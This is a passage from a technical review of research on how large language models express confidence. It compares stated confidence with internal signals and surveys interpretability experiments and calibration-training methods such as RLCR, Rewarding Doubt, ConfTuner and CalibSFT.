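Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. In eight of the tasks, the model chose among fixed options and stated its confidence from 0 to 10. They compared this stated confidence with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The correlation between the two across questions, computed separately for each combination of model, task and prompt, averaged 0.135. A correlation of that size means that one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

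Averaging both signals over each combination and then correlating the averages gives a much higher figure, 0.48. Most of this correlation arises because instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, tend to have higher option probabilities than base models and also state higher confidence. The correlation of averages is 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models. The pooled figure therefore doesn't help someone decide which of a model's answers to doubt.

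The correlations are weak partly because many models use only a few confidence values. Instruction-tuned models often give nearly all their probability to one option and state a number near the top of the scale, so there is little variation in either signal to correlate. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of stated confidence in the 14-billion-parameter base model fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the average correlation for the family fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many internal states produce the same number. In their regressions, a wider spread of stated values went with a higher correlation but also with a larger gap between stated and internal confidence.

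Changing the prompt altered the model's stated confidence more than its relation to the model's probabilities. Insults, praise and irrelevant sentences placed before the question all raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with option probability. Asking the model to report its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. Removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged and had little effect on the probabilities, so asking for confidence probably doesn't disturb the model's internal confidence.

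The survey also includes a task where stated confidence correlated strongly with option probability, but both were poor indicators of whether the answer was correct. The model had to pick out a humorous misspelling of a film or band name, and its accuracy was relatively low. The researchers suggest that both measures may follow how familiar the spelling looks.

Ghosh and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses and pass rules for their comparison. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. For each question they recorded the model's stated confidence, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and the output of a probe. The pooled rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe was 0.086. They report this figure for sampled agreement as well in their introduction, but for the probe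 alone in their appendix. Sampled agreement and the probe were moderately correlated in most combinations of model and question set, partly because the probe's training labels came from the sampled answers.

Recalibrating stated confidence and the probe within each combination of model and question set raises their correlation to 0.83 on the same data. Recalibration moves both signals toward the model's accuracy on that set, so both are high on easy sets and low on hard ones. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the increase therefore mostly reflects differences in difficulty.

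They also asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats. The number and the label correlated at 0.126, the label and the choice at 0.247, and the number and the choice at −0.069. Suppose each format were a noisy reading of one underlying confidence, with independent errors. The correlation between two formats would then be the product of their separate correlations with that confidence, written $\lambda$:

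$$r_{12}\,r_{13}\,r_{23} = (\lambda_1\lambda_2)(\lambda_1\lambda_3)(\lambda_2\lambda_3) = (\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3)^2 \ge 0.$$

The three observed correlations multiply to about −0.002, but under the assumption their product can't be negative. The violation is small and may result from pooling different models, but even without the negative sign the correlations would be too weak for the formats to be interchangeable.

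The model's choices between answering and passing are also hard to reconcile with its numerical confidence reports. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. Answering has a positive expected score if the chance $a$ of being right satisfies $a - 2(1-a) > 0$, so a model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds. About 87% of the numerical reports were 90 or higher, but when the model had the option to pass, it did so on more than a quarter of those questions.

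Any of these correlations could be low because the model had no useful information about its answer, or because it had the information but always wrote "95". A low correlation could also result from how internal confidence was measured. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the prompt affected both the level of answer probability and how well it ranked the answers. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Changing the prompt reversed which signal ranked answers better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only reversals supported by the confidence intervals. A survey could therefore find weak agreement because it measured probability after a bare question and took stated confidence from a different prompt.

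Weakly correlated confidence reports can still be useful. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. Majority voting was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% when each vote was weighted by its stated confidence. Asking for confidence also changed the prompt that produced the answers, so the weighting may not explain the whole improvement.

### Three estimates from the same reasoning

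Models that reason at length before answering make the choice of internal signal harder, since they may be sure of one step and doubtful about the next. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated internal confidence in each step of a reasoning trace in three ways:

- DeepConf takes the most likely candidates for each next token and averages their negative log-probabilities. When one candidate dominates, the others are very improbable and the average is large. The researchers divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1.
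- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) weights token probabilities by how closely the hidden states of a step relate to those of the step before, then blends the result with the confidence from earlier steps.
- The resampling estimate restarts the model from the beginning of a step, samples ten continuations, and takes the share that a judge finds consistent with the original step.

A second language model rated how decisive each step sounded, and the researchers used the faithfulness formula given earlier to compare this rating with each estimate. They then averaged faithfulness, giving equal weight to all parts of the confidence range that each model used. The table shows averages over five question sets for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger one.

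| Estimator | Internal confidence, R1-8B | Internal confidence, QwQ-32B | Faithfulness, R1-8B | Faithfulness, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.730 | 0.813 | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.694 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Resampling | 0.682 | 0.760 | 0.660 | 0.674 |

QwQ-32B is more confident by RCC and resampling but less confident by DeepConf. The smaller model is more faithful by RCC and DeepConf but slightly less faithful by resampling. These comparisons use the same traces and decisiveness ratings, so only the estimate of internal confidence differs.

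Some of the disagreement comes from scale. DeepConf's raw values are divided by 8, which is a practical choice. Dividing by 10 instead would change a raw value of 6 from 0.75 to 0.60 and alter every faithfulness score. Rank correlations avoid most of this problem, but they differ even more. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with resampling. Gani and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to DeepConf's dependence on the local wording of the trace. Many different words can follow a phrase such as "wait, maybe", so the hedge may itself lower the estimate. Resampling instead tests whether the model would take the same step again, which is only weakly related to how decisive its language is.

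The resampling results also confirm the earlier warning about average faithfulness, because the scores were 0.66 and 0.67 even though wording and confidence were barely correlated.

Changing how a model writes can alter its faithfulness even when its internal confidence changes little. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On a set of graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after fine-tuning, while RCC confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness to RCC dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The fine-tuned model wrote more hesitations and self-corrections, but they didn't correspond to lower internal confidence.

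A training target based on internal confidence has to specify a prompt, an estimator and a scale, and a model trained to match one estimate could still state confidence that disagrees with the others. The right estimator depends on what an engineer wants to check. Answer consistency measures repeatability, while output probabilities can show changes after further training. It would also help to test the trained model against an estimator that wasn't used to make its training labels. If training on answer probability also brought stated confidence closer to answer consistency, the model would probably have learned something broader than how to imitate one measurement.

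Even if a model's stated confidence matched an internal estimate, it could still be far from the model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 63% of olympiad mathematics problems right but only 6% of the questions in HLE, a set written by experts in many fields. Its average resampling confidence fell only from 0.73 to 0.65, and RCC from 0.76 to 0.71. DeepConf fell further, from 0.91 to 0.73. These averages measure confidence in individual steps rather than in the final answer, but a model that learned to state any of them as its chance of being right would be badly overconfident on HLE.

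### Where a stated confidence comes from

Changing the hidden states directly can show whether a signal affects the confidence a model reports, which correlations cannot. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They showed the model a question and the short answer it had given earlier, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

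They focused on the newline immediately after the answer. A hidden state in these models can depend only on earlier tokens, so the state at this newline cannot reflect the request for a confidence, which comes later in the prompt. If changing this state alters the stated confidence, the model must have computed something relevant before the request. The alternative is that the model computes its confidence only at the end, by attending to the question and answer.

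The first method was activation steering. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones, and added the difference to the model's activations while it processed a new question. Adding it at the newline raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering also worked at the final colon, just before the model writes its confidence, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the newline or at the colon before the answer.

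Activation patching tests whether a hidden state carries enough information to restore the model's stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the input representations of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which made stated confidence fall to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer. Restoring it at the newline recovered part of the original confidence, and restoring it at the final colon in a late layer recovered nearly all of it. The result at the colon is less informative because the model produces its stated confidence directly from the state there.

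A swap experiment tested whether the newline stores only the answer's content and nothing about confidence. When the researchers moved the newline state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the visible question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Because inserting any foreign state can cause disruption, the researchers also swapped states between questions with similar confidence as a control. The swaps across confidence levels had effects beyond this disruption.

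To trace the path from the newline to the report, they blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token's state draws on earlier ones. In a short version of the prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the reports, no more than a control did. Stopping the colon from attending to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer had its effect in earlier layers, which suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

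Activations at the newline contain information about stated confidence that token probabilities do not. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the newline explained a further 38% at their peak. A model's stated confidence can therefore correlate weakly with its answer probability and still depend on an internal signal. Some of the extra information could come from the topic's familiarity, but activations at the colon after the question and before the answer held much less information about stated confidence, so the answer itself evidently matters.

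The 38% figure needs careful interpretation. The peak is near layer 40, well after the layers where changes at the newline had their largest effects, so some of the information found there may not affect the stated confidence. Probes also found confidence information at positions where steering had no effect. The figure measures how well activations predict the confidence the model states, and the additional signal did not make stated confidence predict correctness better than token probabilities did. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer tokens.

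The prompt's opening line also tells the model that it will see an answer it gave before. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence arises automatically during answering, but this line might already lead the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments provide stronger evidence that the relevant computation happens before the model is asked for its confidence.

The route from answer to reported confidence depends partly on the model and the prompt. The researchers repeated much of the work in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, and again found that the position after the answer plays a special role. However, steering was weaker in Qwen, and replacing the newline state with an average had little visible effect in Magistral, apparently because its reasoning trace held copies of the information. In Gemma, blocking the link between the newline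 and the colon had no effect when more than a hundred tokens separated them in the prompt.

These results suggest that training Gemma to report answer probability would mean teaching it to report something new, since its existing confidence reports depend mostly on something else. A training label read from the hidden state after the answer would be closer to the signal Gemma already uses. Xi and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state before the answer, and interventions at that kind of position had no effect in Gemma. However, their model writes out its reasoning first, so it may have evaluated the answer by then.

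### The decision to answer or abstain

A model can also reveal confidence by declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly the first time. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

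The researchers tested whether GPT-4o's confidence or question difficulty better predicted its decisions to abstain. They measured confidence as the probability of the option GPT-4o chose in the first round, rescaled to be calibrated. They measured difficulty as the share of correct answers in 20 further runs with the options rearranged, which is close to empirical accuracy. Confidence predicted abstention much better, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.106 against 0.019, and difficulty added little once the statistical model included confidence.

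The evidence on stated confidence is less direct. Each model reviewed its first-round answer in a separate prompt and placed its confidence in one of ten classes. These reports had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the rescaled probabilities, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. Yet in all four models they helped predict abstention after the researchers had accounted for both probability and difficulty, so stated confidence contains further information about the decision. Whether stated confidence alone predicts abstention better than correctness does remains untested here, because the comparison with difficulty described above used option probabilities.

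Kumaran and colleagues also looked in Gemma's activations for information about correctness that neither confidence measure captured. The information they found predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, essentially chance. The correctness probe itself reached only 0.59, so it may have missed something, but there is no sign that Gemma abstained because of information about correctness beyond what its confidence measures captured.

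The researchers then steered Gemma during the abstention task. Without steering, its abstention rate was 28.2%. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push toward low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is strong evidence that the activations they changed affect the decision, but weaker evidence that those activations represent confidence. The researchers built the steering direction by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best option to abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. A direction that merely encodes "answer instead of abstaining" would produce the same result.

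A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstention to the real options, and 26% to a change in how confidence affects the decision. The 67% figure has a similar weakness, because Gemma normally chooses its most probable option, so moving probability away from abstention makes it abstain less almost by definition. A direction taken from the first round, when Gemma could not abstain, would have been a cleaner test.

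Abstention also depends on how much confidence a model requires. In a final round, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. For GPT-4o, leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, they estimated that the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

where $C$ is its rescaled probability in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time under a threshold of about 46%. The weight on confidence varied from 0.66 to 1.80 across the four models, and Gemma rarely abstained at all until the researchers reworded the instruction. Two models with the same confidence could therefore abstain at very different rates, which makes the decision a poor substitute for a direct measure of confidence.

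The two intervention studies differ on how closely Gemma's activations just before it answers are related to the confidence it later states. On the trivia questions, they had little relation to stated confidence, and altering them did not change it. On the multiple-choice questions, activations at the corresponding position explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in rescaled probability. The question format probably accounts for much of this difference, because a model that has read all the options can evaluate them before choosing. Consistent with this explanation, activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted almost nothing.

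In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues interpret the pre-answer activations as one rich representation of confidence, which stated confidence and option probability each partly reflect. Most of what the activations predicted about each measure was independent of the other measure. But a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, so it could instead hold two separate signals, which a linear probe could recover just as easily.

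## Training stated confidence on whether answers are correct

Arithmetic suits experiments on confidence because a program can generate any number of questions and grade the answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, used it to train GPT-3 to state its confidence. GPT-3's difficulties with arithmetic differ so much from a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not have helped. Their task collection, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of task, from addition and rounding to naming a prime number. These are divided by number of digits and number format into nearly 200 sub-tasks of varying difficulty.

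### Labels from the accuracy of each question type

For each of about 100 sub-tasks, mostly addition and subtraction, Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions, collected GPT-3's answers, and labeled each answer with the model's empirical accuracy on that sub-task, as a percentage. They then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter model to write this percentage after its answer. The answers stayed fixed, so training could change only the stated confidence.

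Because each question's label is the model's average accuracy on its sub-task, an easy question in a hard sub-task gets too low a label. The coarse labels also made it possible to train for too long. If a model gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, both are labeled 0.5, so a model that states 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one has a perfect Brier score but a large training loss. Lin and colleagues stopped after about 2,700 examples, when the training loss was still falling but the Brier score on the training questions had stopped improving.

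They tested the trained model on two sets of unfamiliar tasks. Questions in the Multi-answer set have several right answers, as in "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65% on this set, compared with 21% in training, so a calibrated model had to raise its confidence. The Multiply-divide set was slightly harder than the training set. The table gives Brier scores for the trained confidence and three alternatives. One alternative is the probability GPT-3 gives to "True" after being trained to write "True" or "False" after each answer. Another is a constant confidence, set to the value that scored best on the training questions.

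| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, trained on sub-task accuracy | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", trained on individual grades | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best on Multi-answer questions but no better than a constant on Multiply-divide, where answer probability did best. Answer probability did poorly on Multi-answer questions partly because of how it is measured. A model that can produce many primes spreads its probability over them, so each one has a low probability even though any of them would be right.

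The range of training labels also limited the model. Lin and colleagues suspected that it would write only the exact percentages that had appeared among those labels. When they trained on Multiply-divide instead, where accuracies above 50% are rare, the Brier score on Multi-answer questions rose to 0.363.

They argued, on evidence they called tentative, that GPT-3 had learned to express uncertainty it already had. Across sub-tasks, errors in stated confidence correlated only modestly with errors in answer probability, so the model wasn't just copying its probabilities. A classifier that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than stated confidence. A linear probe on embeddings of each question and answer (lists of numbers that summarize the text) predicted correctness to some extent on the new tasks. Putting 50 labelled examples in the prompt worked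 almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that the model already had useful features.

This evidence rules out some simple explanations but does not show that the model used its own uncertainty. The comparison with the simple classifier used a version of the model that expressed confidence in words, and the two had nearly equal Brier scores on Multi-answer questions (0.290 and 0.297). An embedding can also predict correctness by encoding the type of question, even if it encodes nothing about how sure the model was. Recognizing the sub-task was enough to minimize the training loss, so the labels provided little incentive to learn more than that. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated individual whose beliefs it doesn't share.

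### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Later methods train on grades of individual answers. In Damani and colleagues' reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes its uncertainty in writing, and states a confidence. It then receives the reward described earlier, correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question.

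They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B twice, once on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and once on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset. In the HotpotQA run, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked the information needed to answer.

On HotpotQA, the confidence term barely reduced accuracy. The model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone, and its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Its Brier score was 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62.1% for every answer would have scored about 0.235, so the trained confidence was only a little more useful than a well-chosen constant. The answer probabilities of the model trained on correctness alone were far too high, but they ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against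 0.69. On these questions, RLCR mainly corrected the scale of the confidence. On mathematics, it also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with a near-chance 0.52 for answer probability.

On six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy was 56.2%, slightly above the untrained model's 53.3%. Damani and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge answers from their text. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.66, nearly as good as RLCR's, but on the other datasets it was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

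They offer three possible reasons for this difference. Reasoning about uncertainty may help, the confidence may become more robust because it has to be adjusted as the model improves, or the model may use the same internal representations for answering and for judging its answers. Only the last would mean that the report draws on the model's own state. An ablation tested part of the first reason by having the trained model state its confidence without writing an analysis. Its ECE on the other datasets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26, so most of the benefit doesn't require the written analysis. The ablation doesn't distinguish between the other two reasons. Access to internal states was not enough by itself, since a linear probe of the answering model's final layer had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA.

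Before the mathematics run, Damani and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune the model on 500 of its solutions, with analyses of their uncertainty written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This raised the final AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on non-mathematical datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%, which is below the model's accuracy before any training.

### Training only the confidence

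One way to keep confidence training from encouraging worse answers is to leave the answers out of the objective. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, then treat the answer as a fixed part of the prompt and train only the tokens that state the confidence. This lets them use the logarithmic score, which would encourage deliberately wrong answers if it were also used to train the answers. They limit the score near confidences of 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 for a right answer and 2.30 for a wrong one, while at 0.5 it is 0.69 for either.

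Training Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA to state its confidence from 0 to 10 reduced its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, with accuracy unchanged at 63.1%. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two Qwen2.5 models also improved on both measures, although the Qwen models still had ECEs of 0.13 and 0.15. Keeping the answers fixed during training does not guarantee that they stay the same afterwards, because the same weights produce the answers and the stated confidence. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 66.9% to 68.3% in Gemma 2 9B.

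On TriviaQA, a probe of Llama 3's hidden states had a slightly better ECE than stated confidence (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82). On questions about common sense and medicine, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.55, while stated confidence reached 0.64 and 0.66. Bani-Harouni and colleagues take their results as evidence that the model's internal state encodes whether an answer is true, and that training lets the model express this. The probe's success on TriviaQA supports the first claim. The second is less certain, because stated confidence transferred better than the probe and so must depend partly on something the probe didn't capture. That could be other internal information or a better judgement of the text.

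Li and colleagues also do not train the answer, since ConfTuner's loss applies only to the confidence token. Accuracy could therefore change only as a side effect of updating the weights. Training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one graded response each, took four minutes on four GPUs.

The training also improved confidence estimates in formats it had not used. After learning to state percentages, the Llama version had an average AUROC of 0.65 when asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, up from 0.57 before training. When Li and colleagues asked it to express uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert these into percentages, the average ECE was 0.15, down from 0.19 before training. The model had therefore learned more than to write smaller numbers, though the results don't show what information it used.

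The table compares the methods before and after training. The last two columns are averages over datasets not used in training, and these datasets differ between papers.

| Method, model and training data | ECE, familiar data | AUROC, familiar data | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
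| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B, HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

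The lower ECE on new datasets doesn't by itself show that a model has learned which answers to doubt. If an untrained model states 0.95 for every answer and gets 55% right, training it to state 0.60 every time would cut its ECE from 0.40 to 0.05, even though its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. Since nearly all untrained models are overconfident, any training that lowers their confidence will tend to lower ECE on other datasets too.

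AUROC would not change in this example, so its rise on new datasets shows that some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones transfers. It ends between 0.60 and 0.68 on the new datasets in every row, even though it ranges from 0.67 to 0.86 on familiar data. The averages also hide cases where little transferred. Rewarding Doubt left ECE on the common-sense questions at 0.29, about where it started, and ConfTuner's AUROC for Ministral was only 0.51 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several implicit steps.

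### Looking inside a model before and after training

If training on correctness only taught a model to state a confidence it already had, the trained report could be both accurate and faithful. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues concluded that something like this happens. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR, then compared its internal states with those of the original model. In their account, the original model already has a weak confidence signal, and training sharpens the late-layer mapping from this signal to a stated number.

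Training reduced the share of the model's wrong answers that came with a confidence above 0.7 from 88.6% to 3.9%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The exact calibration figures are less reliable. The reported ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, but the original model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.523, and ECE cannot be smaller than that gap when both describe the same answers. The trained model's ECE was also 0.036 or 0.119 in other evaluations in the paper.

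Guo and colleagues first used a logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers to show which token each layer favours. At the position where the model writes its confidence, the original model's late layers favoured high numbers for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they favoured low numbers for errors the model gave low confidence. This is partly true by construction, because the researchers had sorted the errors by stated confidence, which is the number the last layer favours. The lens also detects information only once it is in the format used for output, so the result doesn't rule out changes to earlier layers. A two-dimensional plot showed that the final-layer states were more neatly ordered by stated confidence after training, but this is expected when a model uses more of the confidence scale.

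A second comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, with 1 meaning that the arrangements match. At the confidence position, CKA between the original and trained models stayed close to 1 in every layer. CKA can detect some kinds of change, since it fell progressively in the late layers of a separate model that Guo and colleagues trained to flag doubtful steps during its reasoning. However, the usual version of CKA gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most, so training could add a new signal along a minor direction and barely affect the score.

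They also measured how much training changed the model's predictions at each token. Predictions changed far more at individual confidence digits than at individual reasoning tokens, but there were so many reasoning tokens that they accounted for most of the total change. Training therefore affected the reasoning as well as the final confidence report.

The intervention experiment supports only part of the conclusion. Replacing the hidden state at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing states at random points in the reasoning had larger effects. Guo and colleagues infer that the model forms its confidence during the reasoning and only reports it at the end. They call this evidence suggestive, and disrupting the reasoning could affect the output for many reasons unrelated to confidence.

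They also prove, under a simplified model of training, that reinforcement learning can only reweight responses the original model could already produce. This does little to show that the confidence signal was already there, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out any response.

Together, the results make it plausible that training changed how existing representations affect the stated number, without rebuilding most of them. They don't show whether the relevant representation is of the model's confidence or of how difficult the question looks, since both could exist before training and training could sharpen the mapping from either one. A more direct test would find an internal direction in the original model that tracks its confidence, such as one based on answer consistency, and measure whether changing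 it moves the stated confidence more after training than before. The steering experiments on Gemma described earlier show that such interventions are feasible.

### Confidence values that a model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only when the model writes it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026), shows how much this can limit training. They sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered at the top of the scale even when the answers were wrong.

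RLCR did not remove this clustering in Qwen3-8B. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, and the model still used only a few different values for each question. It had shifted probability among its usual values until its average confidence was about right. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

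The cause can be seen in the gradient, which tells training how far to adjust each of the model's choices. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence $p_i$, and let $a$ be the chance that its answer is right. The expected reward for writing $p_i$ is

$$u_i = -(p_i - a)^2 - a(1-a),$$

and the average over all values is $J = \sum_i q_i u_i$. If $\eta_i$ is the score from which the model computes $q_i$, then

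$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = q_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The factor $q_i$ makes the training signal weak for any value the model rarely writes, however good that value is. Suppose an answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.5 with probability 0.01. The gradient for the correct value, 0.5, is about 0.002. If the model were equally likely to write either value, the gradient would be about 0.05, or 25 times as large. In a group of eight sampled responses, the correct value would appear at least once only about 8% of the time. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which can enlarge the update when the value does appear but doesn't make it appear more often.

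Sampling is only part of the problem. For a fixed answer, the expected value of ConfTuner's loss, the tokenized Brier score, is exactly $-J$, so its gradient is also proportional to $q_i$. ConfTuner uses the whole distribution on every example, which avoids the noise of sampling a number, but a value with a probability of 0.01 still gets only a small gradient. This might help explain why ConfTuner left Qwen2.5-7B with an ECE of 0.42 on its own training dataset, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

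In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient that raises the score of a number in the training text is $1 - q_i$, which is 0.99 in the same example. Wang and colleagues use this in CalibSFT, a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and label each response with the average of the share that are correct and the response's own grade (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 are correct, the correct responses are labeled 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then select equal numbers of responses for each label value, so that the model learns to use the whole scale. For wrong responses, they train only the confidence, so that the model does not learn to imitate the reasoning.

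These labels average to the right value for each question (0.6 in the example), but each answer's label falls between that average and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Even a model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to state 0.8 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0, and the later reinforcement learning would have to widen the gap. Wang and colleagues report that adding CalibSFT to five reinforcement learning methods improved calibration and better separated right answers from wrong ones across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

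The starting distribution does not always prevent improvement, since RLCR raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69 in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment. Damani and colleagues began with a base model, whereas Wang and colleagues began with one already trained extensively in reasoning. The gain from the 500-example supervised stage on mathematics fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, but that stage also taught the model how to analyse uncertainty.

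Guo and colleagues' trained model is much better calibrated but shows similar clustering. On 500 questions, it never stated a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5. For the largest group, 182 questions, it stated a confidence of at least 0.5 but below 0.7, yet under repeated sampling it answered these correctly only 38% of the time. Overall calibration can look good even when a confidence value the model often states is much too high.

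### Internal signals as competitors

These studies often measure internal signals, but as alternative predictors of correctness. Damani and colleagues compare RLCR with answer probability and a probe. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare their trained confidence with sequence probability, agreement between sampled answers, and a probe. Their main results report each signal's calibration and AUROC, but not whether the trained confidence agrees with any of the signals on individual questions. Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring this agreement, but they correlate the errors of two confidence measures across sub-tasks, not the measures themselves.

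The omission matters because two signals can have the same AUROC but assign low confidence to different answers. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA could come from stated confidence that closely follows the model's internal probabilities, or from the model having learned which questions tend to lack a needed paragraph.

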